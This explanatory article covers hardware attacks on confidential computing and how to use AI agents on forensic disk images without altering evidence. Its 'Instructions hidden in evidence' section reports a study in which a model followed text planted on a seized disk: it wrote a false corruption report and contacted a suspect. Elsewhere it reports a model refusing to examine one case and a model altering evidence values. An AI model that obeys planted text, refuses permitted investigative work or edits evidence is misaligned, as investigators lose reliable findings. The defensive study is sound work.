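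Host software can also sometimes defeat a guest's hardware protections. A flaw called StackWarp let someone who controlled the host corrupt a protected guest's stack pointer, which tracks where a program stores its temporary data, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). Researchers at the CISPA centre in Germany used it to recover a private key and run code in the guest's kernel. AMD released updates for the main server processors in 2025. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the more than 200 vulnerabilities Intel and AMD announced in November included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software.

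Two attacks from October 2025 used hardware placed between the processor and the memory. For Battering RAM, KU Leuven researchers built a device for less than 50 euros that works on servers with the older DDR4 memory. The attacker needs limited physical access to the server's motherboard. The device behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replace it with an earlier copy (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack broke both SGX and SEV-SNP.

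The TEE.fail attack works on DDR5 memory, and its equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker places a device between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must compromise the operating system's kernel. The processors' encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values and work out keys from them.

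The researchers extracted keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, including, in some cases, the secret keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can produce a valid attestation for an unprotected guest. The researchers used this to run AI work outside Nvidia's protected mode while making it appear to run inside it. The newsroom could then send its document to an unprotected machine after a check that seemed to succeed.

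Intel responded to Battering RAM by stressing that the attacker needs direct access to the hardware, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix TEE.fail. Their position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears other customers or a break-in over the internet, but less reassuring for one who fears the cloud company itself or a government that can send someone into the data centre. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* says these systems are meant to keep data private and intact on remote servers that users do not control, but those users can't see who has opened the server.

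### Three places to run the agent

How much these flaws matter depends largely on who else uses the hardware and what secrets it holds.

| | Shared cloud server | Laptop running several guests | Dedicated offline computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other code on the hardware | Strangers' guests | The user's other guests and programs | None beyond the agent's own system |
| Secrets within reach of a flaw | The customer's data and the host's, possibly other customers' | The host's keys and anything open in another guest | Only what the user copied to it |
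| Who installs the updates | The provider for the host, the customer for the guest | The user | The user, from removable media |
| Who can open the case | The provider's staff | Anyone who gets hold of the laptop | Anyone who enters the room |

A large cloud provider may fix its hosts before it tells the public about a flaw, as Google did in November. Customers have to take much of this on trust, because a tool that checks for such flaws can't fully determine from inside a guest how well the hypervisor protects that guest, according to Sovereign Cloud Stack (2023). A customer who can afford it can rent a whole physical server to avoid sharing hardware with other customers, but this doesn't protect against the provider's staff.

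On a laptop, fewer people can run hostile code, but that code may run on the same machine as the user's most sensitive documents. A reporter can reduce this risk at no cost by shutting down the guest that holds a source's files before opening a suspicious PDF in another. An attacker can learn much less through a side channel if the sensitive guest's memory is empty or no longer in use.

The dedicated offline computer has the same hardware flaws, but exploiting them there gains an attacker as little as an escape would. Stolen data could still leave on the USB stick that carries the agent's results.

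### Updates, threads and cores

Microcode is a small internal program that controls how a processor carries out some of its instructions. Manufacturers can update it, and many fixes for speculative execution flaws depend on such updates. These fixes usually need a kernel update too, because the microcode may only add a way to clear a predictor or cache, which the kernel must then use at the right moment. A user who installs only one of the two updates may have no protection. Microcode updates don't cure Rowhammer, because that fault is in the memory chips.

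Many processors run two threads, or streams of instructions, on each core at once, which Intel calls hyperthreading. The two threads share the core's L1 cache and other internal parts, so the hypervisor can't clear everything between them while both are running. Users can turn this feature off in the firmware settings or in Linux. For StackWarp, the CISPA researchers recommended doing so temporarily for guests with high integrity requirements. Turning it off slows down work that uses many threads, so a user running a local model on the main processor should measure the effect first. For VMScape, Linux kernel documentation describes an alternative setting that keeps one thread from influencing the other's branch predictions.

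A stronger measure is to give the agent's guest whole cores that no other program uses. *Quarantine* (2023) also moved the host's privileged work to different cores from the guests. This design stopped 24 of the 27 attacks of this type then known on Intel processors, and slowed a standard set of small system tests by 11.2% on average. Reserving one core for the agent on a four-core laptop leaves three for everything else. Separate cores still share memory chips and usually a cache, so Rowhammer and some timing attacks remain possible.

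The most dependable protection is to keep valuable secrets off the computer. The proxy that adds the model key to the agent's requests can run on a second machine. A hardware security token can sign messages without releasing its private key to the computer. If a key has to be on the computer, the user can give it a low spending limit and revoke it at the end of the session. An attacker using VMScape could still read such a key in a second, but it would be of little use once revoked.

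### Live systems have the same flaws

A RAM-only system runs on the same processor and memory chips as the installed one, so it has the same hardware flaws. It also keeps more files in memory, which does not prevent another program from inferring their contents while the session is running.

A live system with no virtual machines is not exposed to VMScape, which needs a guest. But the agent and the other programs share one kernel and often one CPU core, so flaws that leak data between processes apply directly. An attack like Phoenix would be worse because, on a computer with vulnerable memory, it could give an ordinary program administrator privileges even if the user had set no administration password in Tails.

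Shutting down ends any leak in progress and clears flipped bits from memory, although the chips' contents take a short time to fade. It can't recover a key that has already leaked, or correct a file that the agent saved to a USB stick after a bit had flipped.

Live systems can also start with outdated security fixes. The processor loses its microcode update whenever the power goes off, so the firmware or the operating system has to load it again at each start. A USB stick last updated in the summer loads the microcode and kernel from that time. Even a home-made system built from Debian's main releases on 12 November would have lacked the fix for AMD's newest flaw. Firmware updates from the computer's manufacturer help because the firmware can load newer microcode before the stick starts, but the user still has to update the stick to get the kernel's part of the fix.

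## Using an agent on digital evidence

An investigator with a seized disk has only one original and must be able to show that it is unchanged, whereas a reporter whose agent damages a downloaded report can usually download it again. The investigator also needs a copy that provably matches the original, a record of every action, and results that another examiner can check. An agent that runs hundreds of commands in an hour makes the record longer and the results harder to check.

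### Hashes, write blockers and chain of custody

Cryptographic hashes, which measured boot uses, can also check whether a disk image has changed. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash from an input of any size. Changing one bit of a disk image changes about half of the hash's bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different image with the same hash. The chance that two different images match by accident is 1 in 2^256, or about 1 in 10^77. The older MD5 still detects accidental changes, but someone who prepares two files together can give them the same MD5 hash.

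A matching hash shows that the image has not changed since the investigator first hashed it, but not whether someone altered the disk before then.

An ordinary computer can alter a disk as soon as someone connects it. CGSecurity's *Forensics* notes that automatic mounting, which makes a disk's files available, updates the date of last use, that opening a file updates its access time, and that an indexing program may add files. Malware on the examiner's computer may also infect the disk. A hardware write blocker prevents these changes. It sits between the disk and the computer, passes on read commands and refuses writes. It cannot stop a solid-state drive's own firmware from clearing deleted data in the background, so two hashes of the same drive may differ. The investigator should copy such a drive early and use the hash of that copy as the reference.

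Chain of custody is the record of who held an item, when, and what they did with it. For a disk image, the record should include the hash at each handover and the software that made the copy.

ISO/IEC 27037 (ISO/IEC, 2012) gives international guidelines for identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence. The identical British edition, *BS EN ISO/IEC 27037:2016* (BSI, 2012), is still current, though under review. In the United States, NIST (2022), the national standards institute, offers similar guidance on preservation for people who manage evidence. According to ISO27001security, a reference site, ISO/IEC 27037 does not cover analysis or admissibility in court. An agent that searches a disk image is doing analysis, so two companion standards are more relevant: ISO/IEC 27041, on whether a method is suitable, and ISO/IEC 27042, on analysis and interpretation. These documents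 all predate today's agents, so investigators have to apply general requirements to a new kind of tool.

### Starting the seized computer

An investigator can use a live system to start the seized computer, or to start a separate computer and examine a copy of the disk there. Starting the seized computer is much riskier.

If the computer is running, a restart destroys what is in its memory, including unsaved documents, running malware and often the key to an encrypted disk. Investigators who need this data copy the memory first, although the copying program changes a little of it. If the computer is off, someone may fail to press the boot menu key in time and start the computer's own operating system, which begins writing to the disk at once. Disconnecting the internal disk while checking the boot settings prevents this.

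Disk encryption is another problem. On many Windows computers, BitLocker relies on measured boot. If the measurements are wrong, the TPM withholds the disk's key and Windows asks for a recovery key. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery overview* lists placing a CD or DVD drive ahead of the hard disk in the boot order as one trigger. Microsoft also warns that BitLocker may treat removable media found during start-up as a change of boot order. Appuals, a technical help site, says a changed boot order triggers recovery with the older TPM 1.2 chips but not with TPM 2.0. Even on a newer computer, switching off Secure Boot so that a stick will start can trigger recovery. Recovery does not erase anything, but without the recovery key the investigator may be unable to read the disk.

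Investigators seldom have a good reason to run an agent on the seized computer. Its firmware may be malicious, and the agent could alter the original evidence. If the storage is soldered to the main board, the investigator may have to start the computer from a forensic live system, but should use that system only to copy the storage.

### CAINE and Tails

CAINE is a Linux live system built for investigators. It sets disks to read-only when it starts, and the user has to unlock a disk before writing to it.

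| | CAINE | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Copying and examining disks | Private communication that leaves no trace on the computer |
| Internal disks | Read-only until the user unlocks them | Not opened unless the user asks, but not write-protected |
| Internet traffic | Ordinary connection | Through Tor |
| Main tools | Disk copying, hashing, file recovery | Web browsing, messaging, encryption |
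| At the end | The user keeps the results on a separate disk | Tails erases the session apart from what the user saved |

Tails is a poor choice for copying evidence because opening an internal disk in it may change the disk's contents. CAINE write-protects disks, but only in software, so an agent with administrator rights could switch the protection off. A hardware write blocker is safer when the disk can be removed. CAINE is also unsuitable for a reporter who needs to hide their network address.

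### Why a read-only mount may still write

Examining a copy on a separate computer avoids most of these dangers, but mounting the copy can still change it. File systems such as ext4, the usual one on Linux, record planned changes in a journal so they can finish them after a power cut. If someone unplugged the seized computer while it was running, the journal probably contains unfinished changes. The kernel completes them when someone mounts the copy, even if they requested a read-only mount.

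Chinner (2024) explains in *Modification of block device by R/O mount* that a "read-only" mount stops users from changing files but does not stop the file system from writing to the disk. Such writes may occur even when the file system is undamaged. A user report, *RO mount of ext4 filesystem causes writes*, describes small writes to disk images on every read-only mount and traces them to a kernel change of March 2023.

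The remedy is to make the device beneath the file system read-only. The kernel then will not mount the disk if mounting requires a write. Chinner suggests an option that skips the journal, but warns that the file system may then look inconsistent because the unfinished changes have not been applied. The investigator can instead put a writable layer over the read-only image, much as a live system does. The journal's changes then go into the layer, and the image stays unchanged.

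Chinner was replying to Bauer (2024), *Modification of block device by R/O mount*. Bauer hashed an image file and two read-only devices built on top of it, and all three hashes matched. After he mounted the upper device read-only, its hash changed but the image file's did not. The file system had probably changed the kernel's copy of the data in memory, but not the file itself. An investigator who checked only the device would have wrongly reported that the evidence had been altered.

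Forensic Focus' *Linux for computer forensic investigators* recommends read-only devices and gives the commands that create them. An agent with administrator rights could undo those commands if they ran in its own guest. Having the virtual machine monitor open the image read-only is safer, because the monitor runs on the host and rejects every write regardless of the guest's settings.

### One disk from start to finish

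Suppose the investigator has a 500 GB disk and wants all correspondence with a certain company.

1. The investigator connects the disk through a write blocker, copies it to an image file and computes the SHA-256 hash of both. At 200 MB per second, one complete read takes about 42 minutes. The hash goes into the custody record, out of the agent's reach. The original goes into storage, and the investigator makes a second copy to work on.
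2. The host attaches the working copy as a read-only virtual disk to a guest with no network card. A second, empty virtual disk gives the agent somewhere to unpack archives.
3. The orchestrator and a local model run outside this guest and send it commands over a virtual socket. A hosted model would leave parts of the evidence in the provider's records.
4. The agent lists the mailboxes, searches them for the company's name and web domain, and unpacks attachments onto the second disk.
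5. The orchestrator logs every prompt, command and complete output outside the guest, with the time. The log also identifies the tools, the orchestrator, the model and the model's settings. For a local model, the hash of the weights file identifies the exact version.
6. The investigator shuts down the guest and hashes the working copy again. If the result matches the first hash, the agent did not change the copy.
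7. The investigator checks each important finding by hand. If the agent reports an email of 14 March that offers a payment, the investigator opens the mailbox in a different program and checks the sender, the wording and the time zone. A plain keyword search then helps to find messages the agent missed.

If the agent wrote its own program to read an unusual mailbox format, the investigator should first test that program on a mailbox with known contents. *AutoDFBench 1.0* (2025) is a framework for testing forensic tools and generated code. The investigator can interpret an unfamiliar trace by consulting ArtCat, a catalogue of forensic artifacts that NIST released in 2026, according to Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, August 12 2026* (2026).

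Another examiner who gives the same model the same prompt may get a different answer, but should be able to repeat the logged commands and get the same output. The final report should therefore base its findings on the commands and files rather than on the model's description of them.

### What the log has to contain

An agent's log can look complete and still lack the link between a finding and its source. Yun, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) with 64 cases from saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. In one case, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it. It gave its source as "in-3", a label for one of its inputs. The log showed that the number appeared in the bill, but without a table linking labels to records, it could not establish that "in-3" meant the bill.

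The researchers asked two language models to reconstruct such links. Without the table, the model Sonnet found every place where the relevant value appeared. But in 28 cases, identifying the record the agent had cited required the table. Sonnet named a source anyway in 26 of them and was right in 22. An ordinary accuracy score would have counted those 22 as successes, although an investigator could not have defended them under questioning. Supplying the table improved both models' results, but switching to random labels did not consistently improve them. An orchestrator that gives its inputs short labels should therefore save the table that explains them.

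The log must also resist later changes. A hash chain combines log entries the way a TPM combines measurements, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute those hashes, so the investigator should regularly copy the latest one somewhere else, such as a colleague's custody record.

### Erasing the workspace and keeping the record

Losing the session protects a reporter, but it would prevent an investigator from showing how the agent reached its findings and might destroy evidence that helps the accused.

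The investigator should decide what to keep before starting. The investigator can delete the guest, its unpacked archives and any malware that ran there, but should keep the original image, the log, the files that support a finding, and the installation files for the tools. The orchestrator should log events to separate encrypted storage as they happen. Before deleting the guest, the investigator should open the saved log and check its hashes.

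This log is sensitive because it may contain private messages from people unconnected to the case. Access rules and a deletion date set by the case protect it better than relying on the workspace to disappear. Passwords and service keys don't belong in the log, since the other side's expert may have a right to read it.

### How much agents find

Agents find a good deal of what is on a disk, but often miss evidence that nobody has pointed them to. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models read-only copies of disks from ten computers the researchers had attacked, along with alerts from a security product. They scored the agents' reports on 280 points. Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions had set off an alert. The agents generally followed up the alerts but often missed changes that had not set one off.

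Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average detection score, 79.0%, but that average leaves out one of the ten computers, which the model refused to investigate. Counting the refusal as zero lowers the score to 71.1%, below seven of the other models. Three language models did the scoring, including Opus 4.7 itself. Even so, the agents averaged 58.8% at finding the mechanisms that let an intruder survive a restart or clean-up, compared with 2.1% for a conventional scan.

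An agent's accuracy depends a lot on the difficulty of the task. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 25 training exercises with 229 questions. Seven of the exercises, with 60 questions, involved memory dumps or disk images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best on these seven, scoring 86.74% on the easy ones and 33.33% on the hard ones. It answered every question correctly in three of them. Newer models would probably do better.

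SANS Institute, a security training organization, ran the largest practical test, a contest in which 90 incident responders evaluated 123 agents (*SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!*, 2026). In one judge's own test, quoted in SANS Institute's *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone*, the winning agent found 119 of 143 traces of a compromise, or 83%. That is impressive for an automatic search, but the 24 traces it missed could include the one that decides a case.

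The contest gives better evidence on protecting the disk. Judges tried to make the agents alter the systems under investigation, and almost every entry blocked these attempts. The fifth-placed agent blocked all 14 destructive attempts, and the hash of the evidence did not change. The restrictions were in the orchestrators' code, not in instructions to the models.

SANS also says that an early prototype analysed a computer's main drive in just over 14 minutes. In one account it says the same work takes a week or longer by hand, and in the other it says a day, so the time saved is uncertain.

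### False and invented findings

According to SANS, the contest entries had effectively ruled out fabrication. The winning agents could record a finding only if it pointed to a real file or log entry. This prevents an agent from inventing a file, but the agent can still misread a real one. Gemini did this in another contest, described in Cyber Triage's *DFIR AI 2026 Challenge Winners*, when it took "DC" to mean a domain controller, a server that manages a company's user accounts. The letters actually came from the Windows XP recycle bin.

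Some agents catch such errors by testing their own conclusions. The fifth-placed SANS entry reran its tools and withdrew a finding of hidden malware that it had earlier confirmed. But SANS Institute has admitted that Protocol SIFT, the experimental system that the contest entries built on, "hallucinates more than the team would like", and says it has not been validated for forensic soundness or for use in court.

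False alarms can outnumber real findings when most of the material is innocent. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built at AWS on 794 cases. The agent recognized 97.1% of the real incidents and rejected 73.4% of the false ones. If 100 out of 1,000 alerts were real, an agent with those rates would confirm about 97 real incidents and about 239 false alarms.

A high accuracy figure may also depend on an assumption. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026) used a model to process 2,000 database rows from a 13 GB phone image. It extracted 42 items, of which 40 were correct. The paper also reports that the model found 100% of the relevant evidence, but it gets this figure by assuming that the model missed nothing.

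A more basic problem is that the prompt tells the model to correct inconsistencies and clean up values. In the paper's own example, an email address containing "heisenbergercarro" becomes one containing "heisenbergcarro", with a confidence of 10 out of 10. This may be a typing error in the paper, but a "corrected" address could belong to a different person. An agent should copy evidence exactly and give any interpretation separately.

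### Instructions hidden in evidence

In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) demonstrate three attacks that use text planted on a seized disk. They connected the forensic program Autopsy to a small local model, Gemma 4 12B, through 18 read-only tools.

In one demonstration, the disk image contained two photographs of rhinoceroses and a fake image classifier output, saved as a text file, that labeled the animals as triceratopses. When the researchers asked whether the case included any rhinoceros pictures, the model answered no and cited the file. It could not view the photographs because the connection to Autopsy returned only text. When the researchers added a tool that supplied the images, the model detected the contradiction. This fix worked for one of the two models they tried.

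The other two attacks needed more permissions. When the model had access to a folder on the investigator's computer, it followed a planted note and wrote a false report there that the disk image was corrupt. When it had internet access, it contacted an address named in the evidence, which could alert a suspect to the examination. Before making that request, the model considered in its reasoning that the note might be an attack, but it complied anyway.

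A virtual machine with no network connection prevents the agent from sending the message to the suspect, and a separate virtual disk for the agent's output confines the false report to that disk. Neither measure would have corrected the answer about the rhinoceroses, which required a way to check the text against the pictures.

Each demonstration was run only once, so the study gives no success rate. In wider tests the attacks often failed because the model never opened the planted file, and they succeeded less often on larger models. However, the researchers did not try to hide the text. A suspect could hide it from a person by using white text on a white page, and a model that receives the extracted text would still read it. The investigator should therefore read the extracted text as well as the page. A suspect may also be able to buy the same commercial forensic product and practise attacks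 on it, because every customer gets the same built-in prompts.

A forged chat log can mislead the agent simply by looking genuine. If it contains no commands to the model, a filter that searches for them will not catch it. Forged evidence can also deceive human examiners, and the remedy in both cases is to compare it with a source the suspect did not control, such as the phone company's records.

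### Malware that detects a virtual machine

An agent can search a disk image without running the programs on it, but if it runs a suspicious program to see what the program does, the virtual machine can affect the result. Programs can detect a virtual machine in several ways. The processor normally reports that a hypervisor is present, virtual devices often have recognizable names, and some operations are unusually slow because the processor has to switch to the hypervisor. A new virtual machine also has few documents and no browsing history. Malware that detects these signs may quit, wait for days or do something harmless.

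If an agent reports that a sample did nothing, the investigator knows only that it did nothing in that virtual machine during that run. Reading the program's code without running it may reveal a check for virtual machines, though malware often compresses or encrypts its code to prevent this. Renaming virtual devices and adding ordinary-looking files removes some of the obvious signs of a virtual machine, but does not hide the delays that virtualization causes.

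The investigator can also run the sample on a dedicated offline computer with no hypervisor and restore the disk from a clean image afterwards. This removes the protection of the virtual machine, and restoring the disk would not undo firmware changes. If the sample behaves differently on the two systems, that is evidence that it checks for virtual machines. The log should describe the virtual or physical hardware used for each run, because an examiner who repeats the test on a different configuration may see different behaviour.
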